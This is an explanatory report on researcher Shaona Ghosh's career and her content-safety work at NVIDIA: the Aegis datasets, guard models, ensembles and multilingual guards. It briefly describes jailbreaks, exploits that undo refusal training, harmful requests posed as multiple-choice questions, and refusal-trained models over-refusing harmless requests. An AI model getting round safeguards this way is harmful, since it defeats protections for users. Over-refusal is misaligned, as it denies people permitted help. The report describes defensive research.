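# Shaona Ghosh: research career and AI safety work at NVIDIA

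## Shaona Ghosh's career from doctoral study to NVIDIA

Shaona Ghosh is a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety at NVIDIA, an American company that makes chips and develops AI models. She is first author of the papers on Aegis, a series of datasets for training software to recognise harmful text. As of 2025 she also chaired a workstream on AI risk at MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems. Her 2016 doctoral thesis was about prediction over networks, and she published her first safety papers in 2024.

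A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Content safety is the task of detecting or preventing harmful material in users' prompts and a model's responses. Developers can train the LLM itself to refuse harmful requests. They can also add a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that the application can block the unsafe ones. Such checks are called guardrails. A risk taxonomy defines what counts as harmful by listing categories of harm, with definitions, that both human annotators and guard models apply.

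In July 2025 Ghosh helped present a tutorial on the safety of large language models (LLMs) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference for research on language software. The slides, *LLM Safety* (2025), include the prompt given to a guard model. It starts with an instruction to check a conversation against a safety policy, followed by a numbered list of categories, such as violence, harassment, threat and privacy, and then the conversation itself. It ends with the required answer format: a rating for the user's message, a rating for the response if there is one, and the names of any categories violated.

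If a user types "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?", the guard model should rate the message "safe" and leave out the category field, because no category covers closing a program. A filter that searched for the word "kill" would wrongly flag it. If the user asked for a menacing note to send to a neighbour, the model should output "unsafe" with the category "Threat".

Whether content is labelled unsafe depends on the taxonomy used, and there is no agreed taxonomy. The presenters complained of "too many non-standard taxonomies" and showed several side by side, including Aegis. One they cited, the AIR Taxonomy of 2024, lists 314 risks in four broad groups, one of which is content safety. It places unauthorised medical or legal advice in a different group, operational risks. A question about the dose of a medicine could therefore be unsafe under one company's taxonomy and safe under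 another's. The presenters advised separating risks only where they need different countermeasures, and tying definitions to law where possible.

They also gave reasons not to rely on the LLM's own training. A model that has learned to refuse tends to refuse harmless requests too. Simple exploits can undo the training, and some models that refuse a harmful request in conversation will answer it when it is posed as a multiple-choice question. These reasons support adding an outside check, but they don't show that the check is hard to fool, and a guard model is itself a trained model that makes errors too.

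### Before NVIDIA

*Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025), the published abstract of the same tutorial, gives the fullest public account of Ghosh's career. Ghosh is one of its ten authors, so she presumably wrote the paragraph about herself. That paragraph covers her doctorate, two postdoctoral posts, and her time at Apple and NVIDIA, but it gives no years, so most of the dates have to come from her papers.

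Ghosh also worked as a research engineer at Samsung and HP, according to Mind the Product's *Shaona Ghosh*, a short author biography from her time at Cambridge. The biography gives no years for these jobs and does not make clear whether she held them before or after her doctorate. She more likely held them before, because she dated her thesis March 2016, had an Oxford address by June of that year and was publishing from Cambridge by September 2017, which left little time for two industrial jobs. At 22, she built a prototype that automated revenue collection at seven solar power plants in India, according to an undated profile from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. The profile, *Dr Shoana Ghosh* (the title misspells her first name), does not name an employer for that project.

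Ghosh's doctoral thesis, *Online Machine Learning for Combinatorial Data* (2016), develops algorithms that learn from networked data arriving one item at a time. She wrote it in Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton, which also funded her, under the supervision of Adam Prügel-Bennett. Her acknowledgements thank the members of Southampton's Vision, Learning and Control group and Mark Herbster of University College London (UCL), who invited her to visit his lab for "a greater part" of the PhD. Those visits explain why the 2025 biography describes the Southampton PhD as "in collaboration with UCL". It does not appear to have been a joint degree, since the title page names only Southampton. The collaboration produced a 2015 paper with Herbster, which the thesis lists among its published parts. Her start date is not in the public record, but her first publication is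 from 2013.

The best evidence for Ghosh's Oxford post is a June 2016 paper, *An Application of Network Lasso Optimization for Ride Sharing Prediction* (Ghosh, Page and De Roure, 2016), which gives her affiliation as the University of Oxford and a contact address at the Oxford e-Research Centre. Mind the Product confirms that she went to Cambridge next. She was a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Engineering there and worked on software that corrects and completes typing. Ghosh and Kristensson (2017) released the trained system from *Neural Networks for Text Correction and Completion in Keyboard Decoding* at a web address belonging to that department, which places her there in or shortly before September 2017. She therefore moved at some point in the fifteen months between the two papers. The IET profile describes the same keyboard project and adds that she belonged to Cambridge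 Robogals, a group that tries to interest girls in science and engineering through coding and robotics, and that she was working on opening a chapter in India.

*Shaona Ghosh*, her page on dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists nothing for 2018, 2019 or 2020, one paper for 2021, and nothing more until 2024. In the 2021 paper, *Joint Learning of Portrait Intrinsic Decomposition and Relighting*, Zehni, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) presented a way to change the lighting in a photograph of a face. The paper gives Ghosh's affiliation as Apple. Mona Zehni, the first author, worked on the project as an Apple intern in the summer of 2020, so Ghosh was probably at the company by then.

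According to the 2025 biography, she spent six years at Apple. Only about six and a half years separate the Cambridge keyboard paper from her first papers on LLM safety, in April 2024. If she went straight from one employer to the next, she joined Apple between autumn 2017 and spring 2018 and left between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. These dates are approximate because six years is a round number, and she may have left Cambridge before the keyboard paper came out.

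Her work at Apple is less clear. Rebedea and colleagues say she worked on "safety, robustness, and privacy" across language, vision and systems that combine the two. Her one paper from those years is on computer vision and has little to do with safety. She may well have done years of safety work at the company, where much research is never published, but the only evidence for it is a single line in a biography.

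### Her position at NVIDIA

Ghosh's first two published papers on LLM safety appeared in April 2024, one about keeping chatbots on topic and one introducing Aegis. She must have joined NVIDIA somewhat earlier, since papers take months to prepare, but her public biographies give no date.

Her most recent confirmed title, from a July 2025 biography, is Senior Research Scientist. The biography says she is "leading efforts in LLM content moderation", which could mean managing staff, directing projects or writing the main papers. The same document lists Christopher Parisien, a frequent co-author, as Senior Manager of Applied Research, "leading research efforts in safety, security, and dialogue". His title, unlike hers, is a management one, and his area includes content moderation.

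Ghosh's publication record supports the same conclusion. dblp lists eleven works by her from 2024 and 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. She is first author of five, including both Aegis papers, the report on the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate and a framework for the safety of AI agents (systems in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools). In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, though on a paper with as many names as the AILuminate report, the first author may instead have coordinated it. She probably directs content-moderation projects and writes them up. She may also supervise people, but no public source shows this. Her chair at MLCommons is a position in a consortium, not a rank at NVIDIA.

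Ghosh was still contributing to NVIDIA's work in the spring of 2026. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's April technical report on a model that takes in text, images, video and audio, groups its contributors by type of work and lists her among 21 people under "Safety". (Sreyan Ghosh, listed under data generation, is a different person.) Neither she nor Parisien is among the 13 people under "Leadership". Safety data made up only about 23,000 of the 30.5 million examples in one training stage and 45,000 of roughly 6 million in the next. The report does not specify which of the 21 prepared this data, so the list is good evidence that Ghosh works at NVIDIA but weak evidence of what she did there.

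PROBE, a second publication from 2026, is a benchmark for detecting false statements in text written by models. It is listed on Ghosh's author page in the ACL's online archive. Two of her eight co-authors, Pavlo Molchanov and Eileen Long, are also on the Nemotron list. No public biography from 2026 updates her job title, so this report uses the one from July 2025.

### Collaborators and the safety group

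Parisien is her most frequent co-author among the safety researchers at NVIDIA. He co-wrote six of the eleven works from 2024 and 2025 and is listed last on five of them, a position often reserved for the senior researcher in machine learning. He has a doctorate in computational linguistics from the University of Toronto. Before joining NVIDIA, he was a research scientist at Nuance, where he worked on virtual assistants and the language of clinical records, and chief technology officer of NexJ Health, which runs a health platform for patients.

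Traian Rebedea co-wrote four of the eleven works with Ghosh. He is a Principal Research Scientist at NVIDIA and an associate professor at the University Politehnica of Bucharest, where he earned his doctorate. He previously co-founded a company called Roboself and was chief data scientist at Wholi. His research is mainly about how to steer a dialogue and keep a model safe over many turns instead of a single question. Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, who co-wrote three works with Ghosh, is a Research Scientist with a master's degree from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He also works on dialogue and on getting models to follow instructions. Both men worked with Ghosh on the April 2024 paper about keeping chatbots on topic.

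Prasoon Varshney has co-written only two works with Ghosh, but they are the two Aegis papers, and he is the second author of both. His background is known from The Org's *Prasoon Varshney*, an undated profile on a third-party website that should be treated with a little more caution. It describes him as a research scientist in AI safety at NVIDIA with a master's degree in computational data science from Carnegie Mellon University and a first degree from the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU). It also lists earlier work as a strategy associate at Goldman Sachs and internships at India's Defence Research and Development Organisation and at NVIDIA.

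The ACL archive lists fewer papers with the same people (four with Parisien, three with Rebedea, one with Varshney) because it covers only ACL publications and omits the first Aegis paper, among others. It also splits Sreedhar's three papers between two versions of his name. The ranking is the same, except that Rebedea and Sreedhar tie.

These people's positions within NVIDIA have to be inferred from titles and author lists. Parisien's title puts him in applied research. Jonathan Cohen heads that area, and is identified as its vice president in Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, an interview about NVIDIA's tools for deploying language models. One of those tools, NeMo Guardrails, lets customers put checks around a model, so research on guard models has an obvious use there. Cohen is also listed under "Leadership" in the Nemotron list. It seems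 likely that Ghosh belongs to Parisien's group and that the group reports to Cohen, perhaps through others, though neither reporting line is public.

Members of the group also work on company policy. Parisien and Leon Derczynski, a Principal Research Scientist who works on LLM security, wrote *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) with Barnaby Simkin and Nikki Pope. It describes how NVIDIA identifies and limits the risks of its most advanced models. They wrote that NVIDIA was not then developing frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, but that its existing risk framework could be applied to new capabilities as they emerged. The document took effect in August 2025. Ghosh was not an author, but three months later Simkin and Pope were among her eleven co-authors on the agent safety framework, a paper that did not include Parisien, Rebedea, Sreedhar or Varshney.

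## Doctoral and postdoctoral research before NVIDIA

In her doctoral thesis, Ghosh worked on predicting the labels of nodes in a network, or graph, one at a time. In one of her datasets, the nodes are computers that host websites, and two hosts are linked if a page on one links to a page on the other. Each host is either spam or normal. The learning algorithm starts with the links and a few labels. It then predicts the label of one host at a time and is given the correct answer after each prediction. Linked hosts tend to share a label, so each answer is also evidence about the host's neighbours.

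To use that evidence fully, the learner would have to compare complete labellings of the network, but there are far too many. Ten nodes with two possible labels each have 1,024 labellings, and each extra node doubles the number. For the 9,072 hosts in the spam dataset, the number of labellings has more than 2,700 digits.

### Experts, regret and mistake bounds

Ghosh approached the problem through online learning, in which an algorithm predicts one item at a time and adjusts after seeing each outcome. Most machine learning has a separate training phase and assumes that later data will resemble the training data. Online learning doesn't require that assumption, and an adversary may even choose the data. Because an adversary can make any learner perform badly, researchers compare the learner with a set of experts, which can be any sources of predictions, such as simple rules, other algorithms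 or people. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best overall.

Ghosh described, and later adapted, a standard method called Weighted Majority. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights behind each label, predicts the label with the larger total, and then reduces the weight of every expert that was wrong. In the invented example below, three experts judge four hosts, and each error halves an expert's weight. The number beside each prediction is that expert's weight at the start of the round.

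| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Total for spam | Total for normal | Combined prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam, 1 | normal, 1 | normal, 1 | 1 | 2 | normal | spam |
| 2 | normal, 1 | spam, 0.5 | normal, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | normal | normal |
| 3 | spam, 1 | normal, 0.25 | normal, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | spam | spam |
| 4 | normal, 1 | spam, 0.125 | normal, 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 | normal | spam |

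By the third round A outweighs B and C together, so the learner is right where a simple majority vote would have been wrong. Over the four rounds the learner makes two mistakes and A, the best expert, makes one, so the regret is one. A simple majority vote would have made three mistakes.

If losses can take any value between 0 and 1, a variant of this method keeps regret after T rounds with N experts below √((T/2) ln N). For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round, and the per-round bound shrinks with more rounds. The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, so a learner with ten poor experts can still do poorly.

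A mistake bound is a ceiling on the total number of wrong predictions. The simplest one belongs to the Halving algorithm, which follows the majority of N experts, one of whom is assumed to be always right, and discards every expert that errs. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. But if the experts are the 1,024 possible labellings of a ten-node network, the bound is ten mistakes on ten nodes, which guarantees nothing. A useful bound needs some reason to rule out most labellings. If the ten nodes form a chain and the label changes exactly once along it, for example, only 18 labellings fit, and the learner makes at most four mistakes.

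### Predicting labels with minimum cuts

*Online Prediction at the Limit of Zero Temperature* (Herbster, Pasteris and Ghosh, 2015) is based on the premise that linked nodes usually agree. It was presented at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. It is Ghosh's most theoretical publication, but she credited Herbster with the main idea, and Herbster and Stephen Pasteris, also of UCL, with the mathematical analysis. She built the simulations that tested the idea, wrote the code for the algorithm and its competitors, and ran the experiments.

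The paper expresses the preference for agreement through the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. It gives each labelling u a probability:

p(u) ∝ exp(−φ(u)/τ)

Here φ(u), the cut size, is the number of links whose two ends have different labels, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the model favours agreement. A labelling with three such links is about 2.7 times as probable as one with four at τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, all the probability falls on the minimum cuts, which are the labellings with the smallest cut size among those that match the known labels. There may be many minimum cuts, and the model predicts whichever label a node has in more of them.

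Finding one minimum cut is easy, but counting them all is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind. No efficient method is known for any of these problems. Herbster and colleagues also proved that computing the prediction is NP-hard. They therefore looked for an approximation that doesn't require counting.

Their algorithm first merges all nodes known to have label 0 into one start node, and all those known to have label 1 into one end node. It then finds as many paths as possible from start to end that share no link. The number of these paths equals the size of the minimum cut, because a cut must break them all. The algorithm uses these paths to build a smaller network, the Picard–Queyranne graph, by merging any nodes whose labels match each other in every minimum cut. In the paper's illustration, 12 nodes shrink to five groups. The links in this smaller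 network have a direction, and a label can change from 0 to 1 along them but never back.

To predict a node's label, the algorithm compares the longest directed path from the start to the node's group with the longest path from there to the end. If the first is no longer than the second, it predicts 0, and otherwise 1. The authors proved that using the shortest path, which seems a more natural measure of closeness, leads to more mistakes in the worst case. The longest path works for much the same reason as the Halving algorithm. Suppose the prediction is 0 and the answer is 1. Everything downstream of the node must then be 1, and since the downstream path was at least as long as the upstream one, the mistake determines the labels on at least half of the route through that node. If an answer contradicts every current minimum cut, the algorithm rebuilds the smaller network with a larger cut.

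The resulting mistake bound treats each cluster separately, where a cluster is a connected set of nodes that share a correct label. When b links leave a cluster, the algorithm makes at most one mistake there if more than b separate paths join every pair of nodes inside it. If the cluster is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the bound grows with b times the logarithm of the cluster's diameter, which matches the best possible result. For other clusters, the bound can grow with the square of b.

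Two rival methods had bounds that depended on the worst cluster in the network. The paper gives an example with two dense groups, each with a long tail, where the rivals' bounds grow in proportion to the number of nodes and the paper's own bound grows only with its logarithm. This compares guarantees, not the mistakes the methods would actually make. According to the paper, a rival's bound can also be better when clusters are compact but have many links between them.

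One of the four NIPS reviewers of *Online Prediction at the Limit of Zero Temperature* thought the paper assumed that the labels follow the Ising model. In their published reply, the authors said that an adversary chooses the labels. The model determines how the algorithm predicts, and the bound holds for any labels, although it is useful only if few links join nodes with different labels. Another reviewer noted that the time to label a whole network grows with the square of its size, so the method suits only small and medium problems.

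### What the thesis experiments found

Ghosh compared the longest-path algorithm with label propagation, an established method that spreads known labels smoothly across a network. Most of her datasets were not networks, so she built networks from them by linking each item to the three items most similar to it and adding enough links to connect everything. Her main results include the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

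| Task | Labels given | Longest path | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 3s (1,000 images) | 8 | 50.4% | 98.0% |
| Handwritten 2s and 3s (1,000 images) | 32 | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Spoken letters, A–M or N–Z (7,797 recordings) | 32 | 52.4% | 66.1% |
| Spoken letters, A–M or N–Z (7,797 recordings) | 2,048 | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Newsgroup messages, two groups of topics (16,242) | 800 | 54.9% | 82.5% |
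| Newsgroup messages, two groups of topics (16,242) | 6,000 | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Artificial striped image (3,600 pixels) | 450 | 99.8% | 94.8% |

With few labels, the new algorithm could do no better than guessing. Ghosh traced this to trivial minimum cuts. When only four images of one digit have labels, the minimum cut may separate those four from all the other images, which then get the other label. That would label 504 of the 1,000 images correctly, matching the 50.4% in the table.

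With more labels, the two methods were close on real data, and the new one was clearly ahead only on the artificial stripes. Ghosh wrote that longest-path "outperforms labelProp consistently" on the handwritten digits, but her figures do not support that. The accuracies also count the labels the algorithm was given. Excluding the 6,000 given labels lowers accuracy on newsgroup messages from 89.0% to about 83%. To save computing time, she supplied all the known labels at once, so the experiments did not test the mistake bound for online prediction.

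### Other problems in the thesis

Another chapter extends the approach to more than two labels. Ghosh illustrated it with a constituency of 30,000 voters and three parties, which has 3^30,000 possible combinations of votes. Her method, a mean-field approximation, estimates each voter's probabilities using only those of the voter's friends and relatives, so it computes only 90,000 numbers. The drawback is that it treats the voters as independent once those estimates are fixed.

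In the problems so far, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction and can score every expert. But a website that chooses which advertisement to show learns only whether visitors clicked on that one. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner must choose between an option that has done well and one it knows little about. Ghosh and her supervisor, Adam Prügel-Bennett, studied this problem in "Ising Bandits with Side Information" (2015). Their learner chooses actions on a network whose labels are mostly hidden, and uses the links and the few known labels as side information. It again uses minimum cuts, which it computes with a faster, relaxed version of the problem.

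The last research chapter returns to experts, this time with conflicting goals, such as making a computer program run faster while using less power. Since no single expert may be best at both, the aim is to find Pareto-optimal solutions, which cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Ghosh tried three ways of updating the experts' weights and reported that her algorithm did better in simulations than traditional approaches under similar assumptions. This was her earliest published work, from 2013, and she weighted experts again in her first Aegis paper eleven years later.

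### The turn to neural networks

In the thesis, Ghosh decided by hand what counted as similar and which items to link. Mind the Product's *How To Learn From Structure In Your Product Data* (2016) summarises a talk for product managers in which she contrasted this manual approach with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and can learn its own representation of the data. The first half covered how to prepare data by finding out how it was sampled, cleaning and scaling it, and plotting it before choosing an algorithm. The second half introduced deep learning. Her main advice was that no algorithm suits every kind of data, a point she had also made in the thesis.

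At Cambridge, Ghosh and Kristensson built a neural network that corrected and completed typed text. Its first part read the text letter by letter, because a misspelt word may not be in any vocabulary. Its second part used the context to choose whole words. For example, "yello" should become "hello" in "Say yello to him" but "yell" in "Don't yello at me". For training data, they took 39,172 spelling mistakes from Twitter and inserted them into film subtitles wherever the same words occurred, which gave them about two million sentences.

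On subtitles held back from training, the network got 98.1% of words right but only 68.9% of whole sentences. It beat a Transformer, a then-new design that now underlies most large language models, which scored 78.7% and 55.8%. The comparison is weak evidence about the two designs, because the Transformer worked only with letters and trained for two hours, while the other network trained for 24.

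Ghosh and Kristensson also asked eight people to copy sentences from real emails without correcting their typing. They measured the character error rate, the share of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to recover the intended text. After the network corrected the typing, this rate averaged 2.1% on physical keyboards and 2.6% on touchscreens. VelociTap, an earlier system that Kristensson had helped build, reached 1.6% on touchscreens, but it had trained on more than a billion words and took up 1.5 gigabytes. The new network had trained on 12 million words and took up 200 megabytes, which made its higher error rate a reasonable trade for a phone in 2017.

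The 2.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. VelociTap could not run on the physical-keyboard data, so the result could not be compared with a leading system. The study was small and accepted only typing with an average error rate below 10%. The paper does not give the average error rate before correction, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The network also did badly for one touchscreen user who often ran words together, an error absent from the training data.

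At Apple, Zehni and colleagues worked on relighting portraits. Their network split a photograph of a face into skin colour, the direction each point of the surface faces, and lighting. Replacing the lighting then produced a new picture of the same face. The split is difficult because many splits fit the same photograph, since a dark patch may be dark skin or a shadow, and the correct split for a real face is expensive to obtain.

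To solve this, the team trained the network on pairs of pictures of the same face under different lights. The network estimated the lighting in each picture, swapped the two estimates, and was penalised if the results did not match the original pair. When the team removed this check and gave the network only the correct lighting, the network could not separate skin colour from shape. On Photoface, a set of real faces photographed under several lights, the full method's estimates of surface direction were off by an average of 11.8 degrees, compared with 12.8 for the best earlier method.

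The gain was small, and the errors varied more from case to case than the earlier method's. The new method also assumed that skin is matte, which leaves out shiny highlights. The team made many of the training pairs by relighting celebrity photographs using another network's estimates of colour and shape, so that network's errors could carry over into the new one.

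## The Aegis safety datasets and the guard models trained on them

A guard model learns what to flag from labelled examples, and few suitable examples were public in early 2024. Meta had released its guard model, Llama Guard, without publishing all of the training data. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for others to use and trained their own guard models on part of it.

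Ghosh and her colleagues began with the harm categories that Llama Guard shared with OpenAI's and Google's moderation tools, then separated some that Llama Guard had merged, such as violence and hate. This gave 13 main categories and nine rarer ones, including fraud and malware. They also added a "Needs Caution" label for messages too ambiguous to call safe or unsafe.

The prompts came from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic, and the responses came from Mistral, an openly available language model. Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three labels for each. They agreed about 74% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable with material like this, but it makes test scores harder to interpret, because a guard model that contradicts the majority label may still match one annotator's label. The categories were also very uneven,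 with 2,979 examples of criminal planning, 91 of threats, and 66 of sexual content involving minors.

### Defensive and permissive guards

The team fine-tuned Llama Guard twice on the first 11,000 examples. They trained the "defensive" version to classify content labeled "Needs Caution" as unsafe and the "permissive" version to classify it as safe. They also made a defensive guard from NeMo43B, a larger NVIDIA model.

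The usual measure of a guard model is its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and R is recall (the share of harmful messages that the model flags). The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. Two of the test sets, OpenAI's moderation data and ToxicChat, came from outside the project.

| Guard | Aegis test set | OpenAI data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
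| Llama Guard, unchanged | 62 | 76 | 58 |
| Llama Guard, defensive | 85 | 68 | 64 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 76 | 77 | 68 |
| NeMo43B, unchanged | 83 | 59 | 47 |
| NeMo43B, defensive | 89 | 71 | 66 |

The defensive Llama Guard scored 23 points higher than the unchanged Llama Guard on the project's own data but eight points lower on OpenAI's. The 23-point gain overstates the improvement, because the unchanged model used Meta's category list while the test followed the Aegis one. On a measure of how well a guard ranks messages by harmfulness, regardless of its cutoff between safe and unsafe, the two were almost level on the Aegis test set, at 93.0 and 94.1, so training seems mostly to have changed the cutoff.

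NVIDIA used the defensive Llama Guard in Cosmos, its platform for generating video to train robots and self-driving cars. A keyword blocklist screens each prompt, and the guard then judges the prompt as a whole. If the guard rates it unsafe, Cosmos generates no video. The stricter version is a sensible choice because a user whose prompt is wrongly blocked can reword it.

### Choosing among guards as feedback arrives

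No single guard performed best on every test, so Ghosh and her co-authors proposed running several and learning which to trust. This is the expert problem from Ghosh's thesis, with guard models as the experts. The guards start with equal weights, as in Weighted Majority, but the system picks one guard at random for each message, with probability proportional to its weight, instead of adding up the weights. After feedback, it multiplies each guard's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that guard's loss on the message and η controls how quickly the weights change.

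The team set η to 0.05, so a mistake with a loss of 1 cuts a guard's weight by about 5%. If one of two guards makes 20 more such mistakes than the other, its weight falls to 37% of the other guard's, and the system picks the better guard 73% of the time. A variant perturbs the weights, which helps the system switch when a different guard starts doing better.

It would be expensive to run every guard on every message or to have a person check each verdict, so the proposal alternates between a short phase with feedback and a much longer one in which only the best guard runs and a compliance team monitors it.

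Ghosh and colleagues cited the standard literature on learning from experts but none of her earlier papers, and did not mention the thesis, so the link is visible only in the method. Their statement of contributions names Ghosh as main author and credits Varshney with evaluating the individual guards, Erick Galinkin with testing them against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), and Parisien with management, so the ensemble was probably Ghosh's part.

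The evidence for the ensemble is limited. The team simulated a stream of messages from OpenAI's dataset and used GPT-4 to supply the feedback, so the "best" guard was the one whose labels matched GPT-4's most often. The guarantee is also only relative to the best guard in the ensemble. All three guards were trained on the same 11,000 examples and probably made some of the same mistakes, which reweighting could not correct.

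### Aegis2.0 and the right to sell what it trains

In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) dropped the ensemble and concentrated on the data. They wanted a training set that companies could use in products, which ruled out many existing datasets. GPT-4 had generated 85% of the training data for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, and this limited the data's commercial use. The ToxicChat and BeaverTails datasets contained responses from models whose own training data raised similar problems.

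The NVIDIA team therefore used only models whose terms allowed commercial use. The prompts came from four public sources, including collections of jailbreaks, and a legal department checked the sources' licences. Mistral again wrote most of the responses.

The taxonomy has 12 core categories and nine finer ones. The core categories cover violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, harassment, threats, profanity, suicide and self-harm, weapons, drugs, criminal planning and privacy. When none of these fitted, annotators chose "Other" and described the problem in their own words. The team later sorted these notes into the finer categories, such as manipulation, fraud, malware and unauthorised advice.

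"Needs Caution" remained and was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples. Ghosh and colleagues argued that a gaming chatbot might tolerate dark humour that a business product should block, so each developer could decide how to treat the label. But they treated it as safe in all their reported experiments and left a defensive version for later.

The team reported 12 annotators, 86,736 labels and about 74% agreement, the same figures as in 2024. These can't all describe the new dataset, because 29,048 examples with three labels each would need at least 87,144 labels. The team probably reused the older figures, so the agreement on the finished dataset is uncertain.

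#### Labels for responses

The annotators had labeled each conversation as a whole, so a conversation in which the model declined a harmful request counted as unsafe even though the response was fine. To label the prompt and response separately, the team marked both safe if the annotators had called the conversation safe. Otherwise, the team marked the prompt unsafe and had a "jury" of three language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) label the response by majority vote.

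When the team copied the conversation's label onto the response instead of using the jury, the guard's average F1 fell from around 80 to 65.3. But the team had chosen the jurors and their instructions by how closely they matched WildGuard's labels on 2,000 examples, not by how closely they matched human judgements of responses. Any systematic mistake in WildGuard could therefore have influenced the choice. Licensing prevented the team from using WildGuard's labels directly if it wanted to keep commercial rights. In an experiment that did use them, the average F1 was 82.4, against 80.8 with the jury's labels.

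Mistral had also complied with many harmful requests, so the dataset had too few refusals. The team had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 more, using strategies such as offering other help or explaining the consequences. These brought the dataset to 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 were prompts alone and 17,368 were prompts with responses. The added refusals raised average F1 by only half a point, but the score for judging responses on XSTest, a test of borderline cases, rose from 84.7 to 88.3.

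#### How the guard compared

The team fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by training a small set of added weights. Training took about an hour on eight NVIDIA chips. Llama Guard 3 is the most informative comparison because it starts from the same model. The last column shows results for a version also trained on conversations about staying on topic.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Aegis2.0 guard | With topic data |
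|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI data, prompts | 78.8 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| WildGuard test, prompts | 76.8 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard test, responses | 70.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| XSTest, responses | 90.4 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| Average of the four | 79.0 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 |

The paper gives Llama Guard 3 an average of 76.4, but that model's four scores average 79.0. The Aegis2.0 guard therefore leads it by 1.8 points, not 4.4, and Llama Guard 3 did better on two of the four tests. WildGuard did best overall, but it had an advantage because its own makers created two of the tests and, according to Ghosh and her co-authors, XSTest also resembled its training data.

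The new guard scored highest on the Aegis2.0 test set, with 86.8 on prompts against 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. That set shares its taxonomy, annotators and jury with the training data, so the result mostly shows that the guard had learned NVIDIA's definition of harm. This is useful to developers who accept that definition, but the external scores are a better guide for anyone else.

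#### Adding conversations about staying on topic

The topic data came from *CantTalkAboutThis*, the other safety paper that Ghosh co-wrote in April 2024. Its dataset has 1,080 conversations in nine domains, including health and banking. Each gives a chatbot detailed instructions for a task, such as helping someone book an eye test, and includes distracting questions that the bot should deflect. Deciding whether a question breaks the instructions resembles deciding whether a message breaks a safety policy, so the team expected training on the topic data to help with safety as well.

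They tested this on four kinds of request that the guard's training policy did not cover. F1 rose from 72.2 to 74.8 on financial advice, from 87.5 to 89.0 on legal advice, from 89.5 to 94.1 on medical advice, and from 69.9 to 77.2 on prompts for explicit images. This is the paper's most practical result, because a company that adds a rule would like the guard to follow it without retraining. However, the test prompts were synthetic, and real users' prompts may be less tidy.

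The gain on the standard tests, from 80.8 to 81.6, is harder to attribute to the topic data. The combined model appears to have received a full description of each category, while the guard it was compared with received only the category names. A guard given the descriptions but no topic data averaged 81.2.

### From Aegis to the Nemotron guards

Aegis2.0 was mainly in English. NVIDIA renamed it the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 386,661 samples in nine languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Ghosh is seventh of the 11 authors, and her larger contribution was the dataset and taxonomy that the paper built on.

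CultureGuard's method needs no human annotators. A language model picks out examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrites them in English for the target culture, changing details such as names, festivals and food. Google Translate then translates them into the target language. The pipeline translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. The team also added about 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks and translated them.

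The resulting guard averaged an F1 of 84.2 across eight multilingual tests, compared with 64.2 for the English-trained Aegis2.0 guard, so training in several languages helped. The new guard beat PolyGuard-Qwen, an existing multilingual guard, by only about one point. Cultural rewriting added 1.1 points over plain translation. GPT-4o rated the rewrites 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some came back unchanged.

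Mistakes that Aegis2.0's guard made in English could easily carry over into eight other languages, because the guard checked the labels after translation and was one of four models in the jury that labelled the rewritten examples. The jury also included PolyGuard-Qwen, even though Joshi and colleagues had questioned its commercial viability because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. They acknowledged that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to one culture.

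NVIDIA released the guard as *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Its documentation lists 23 categories, which matches the 12 core and nine finer categories plus "Other" and "Needs Caution".

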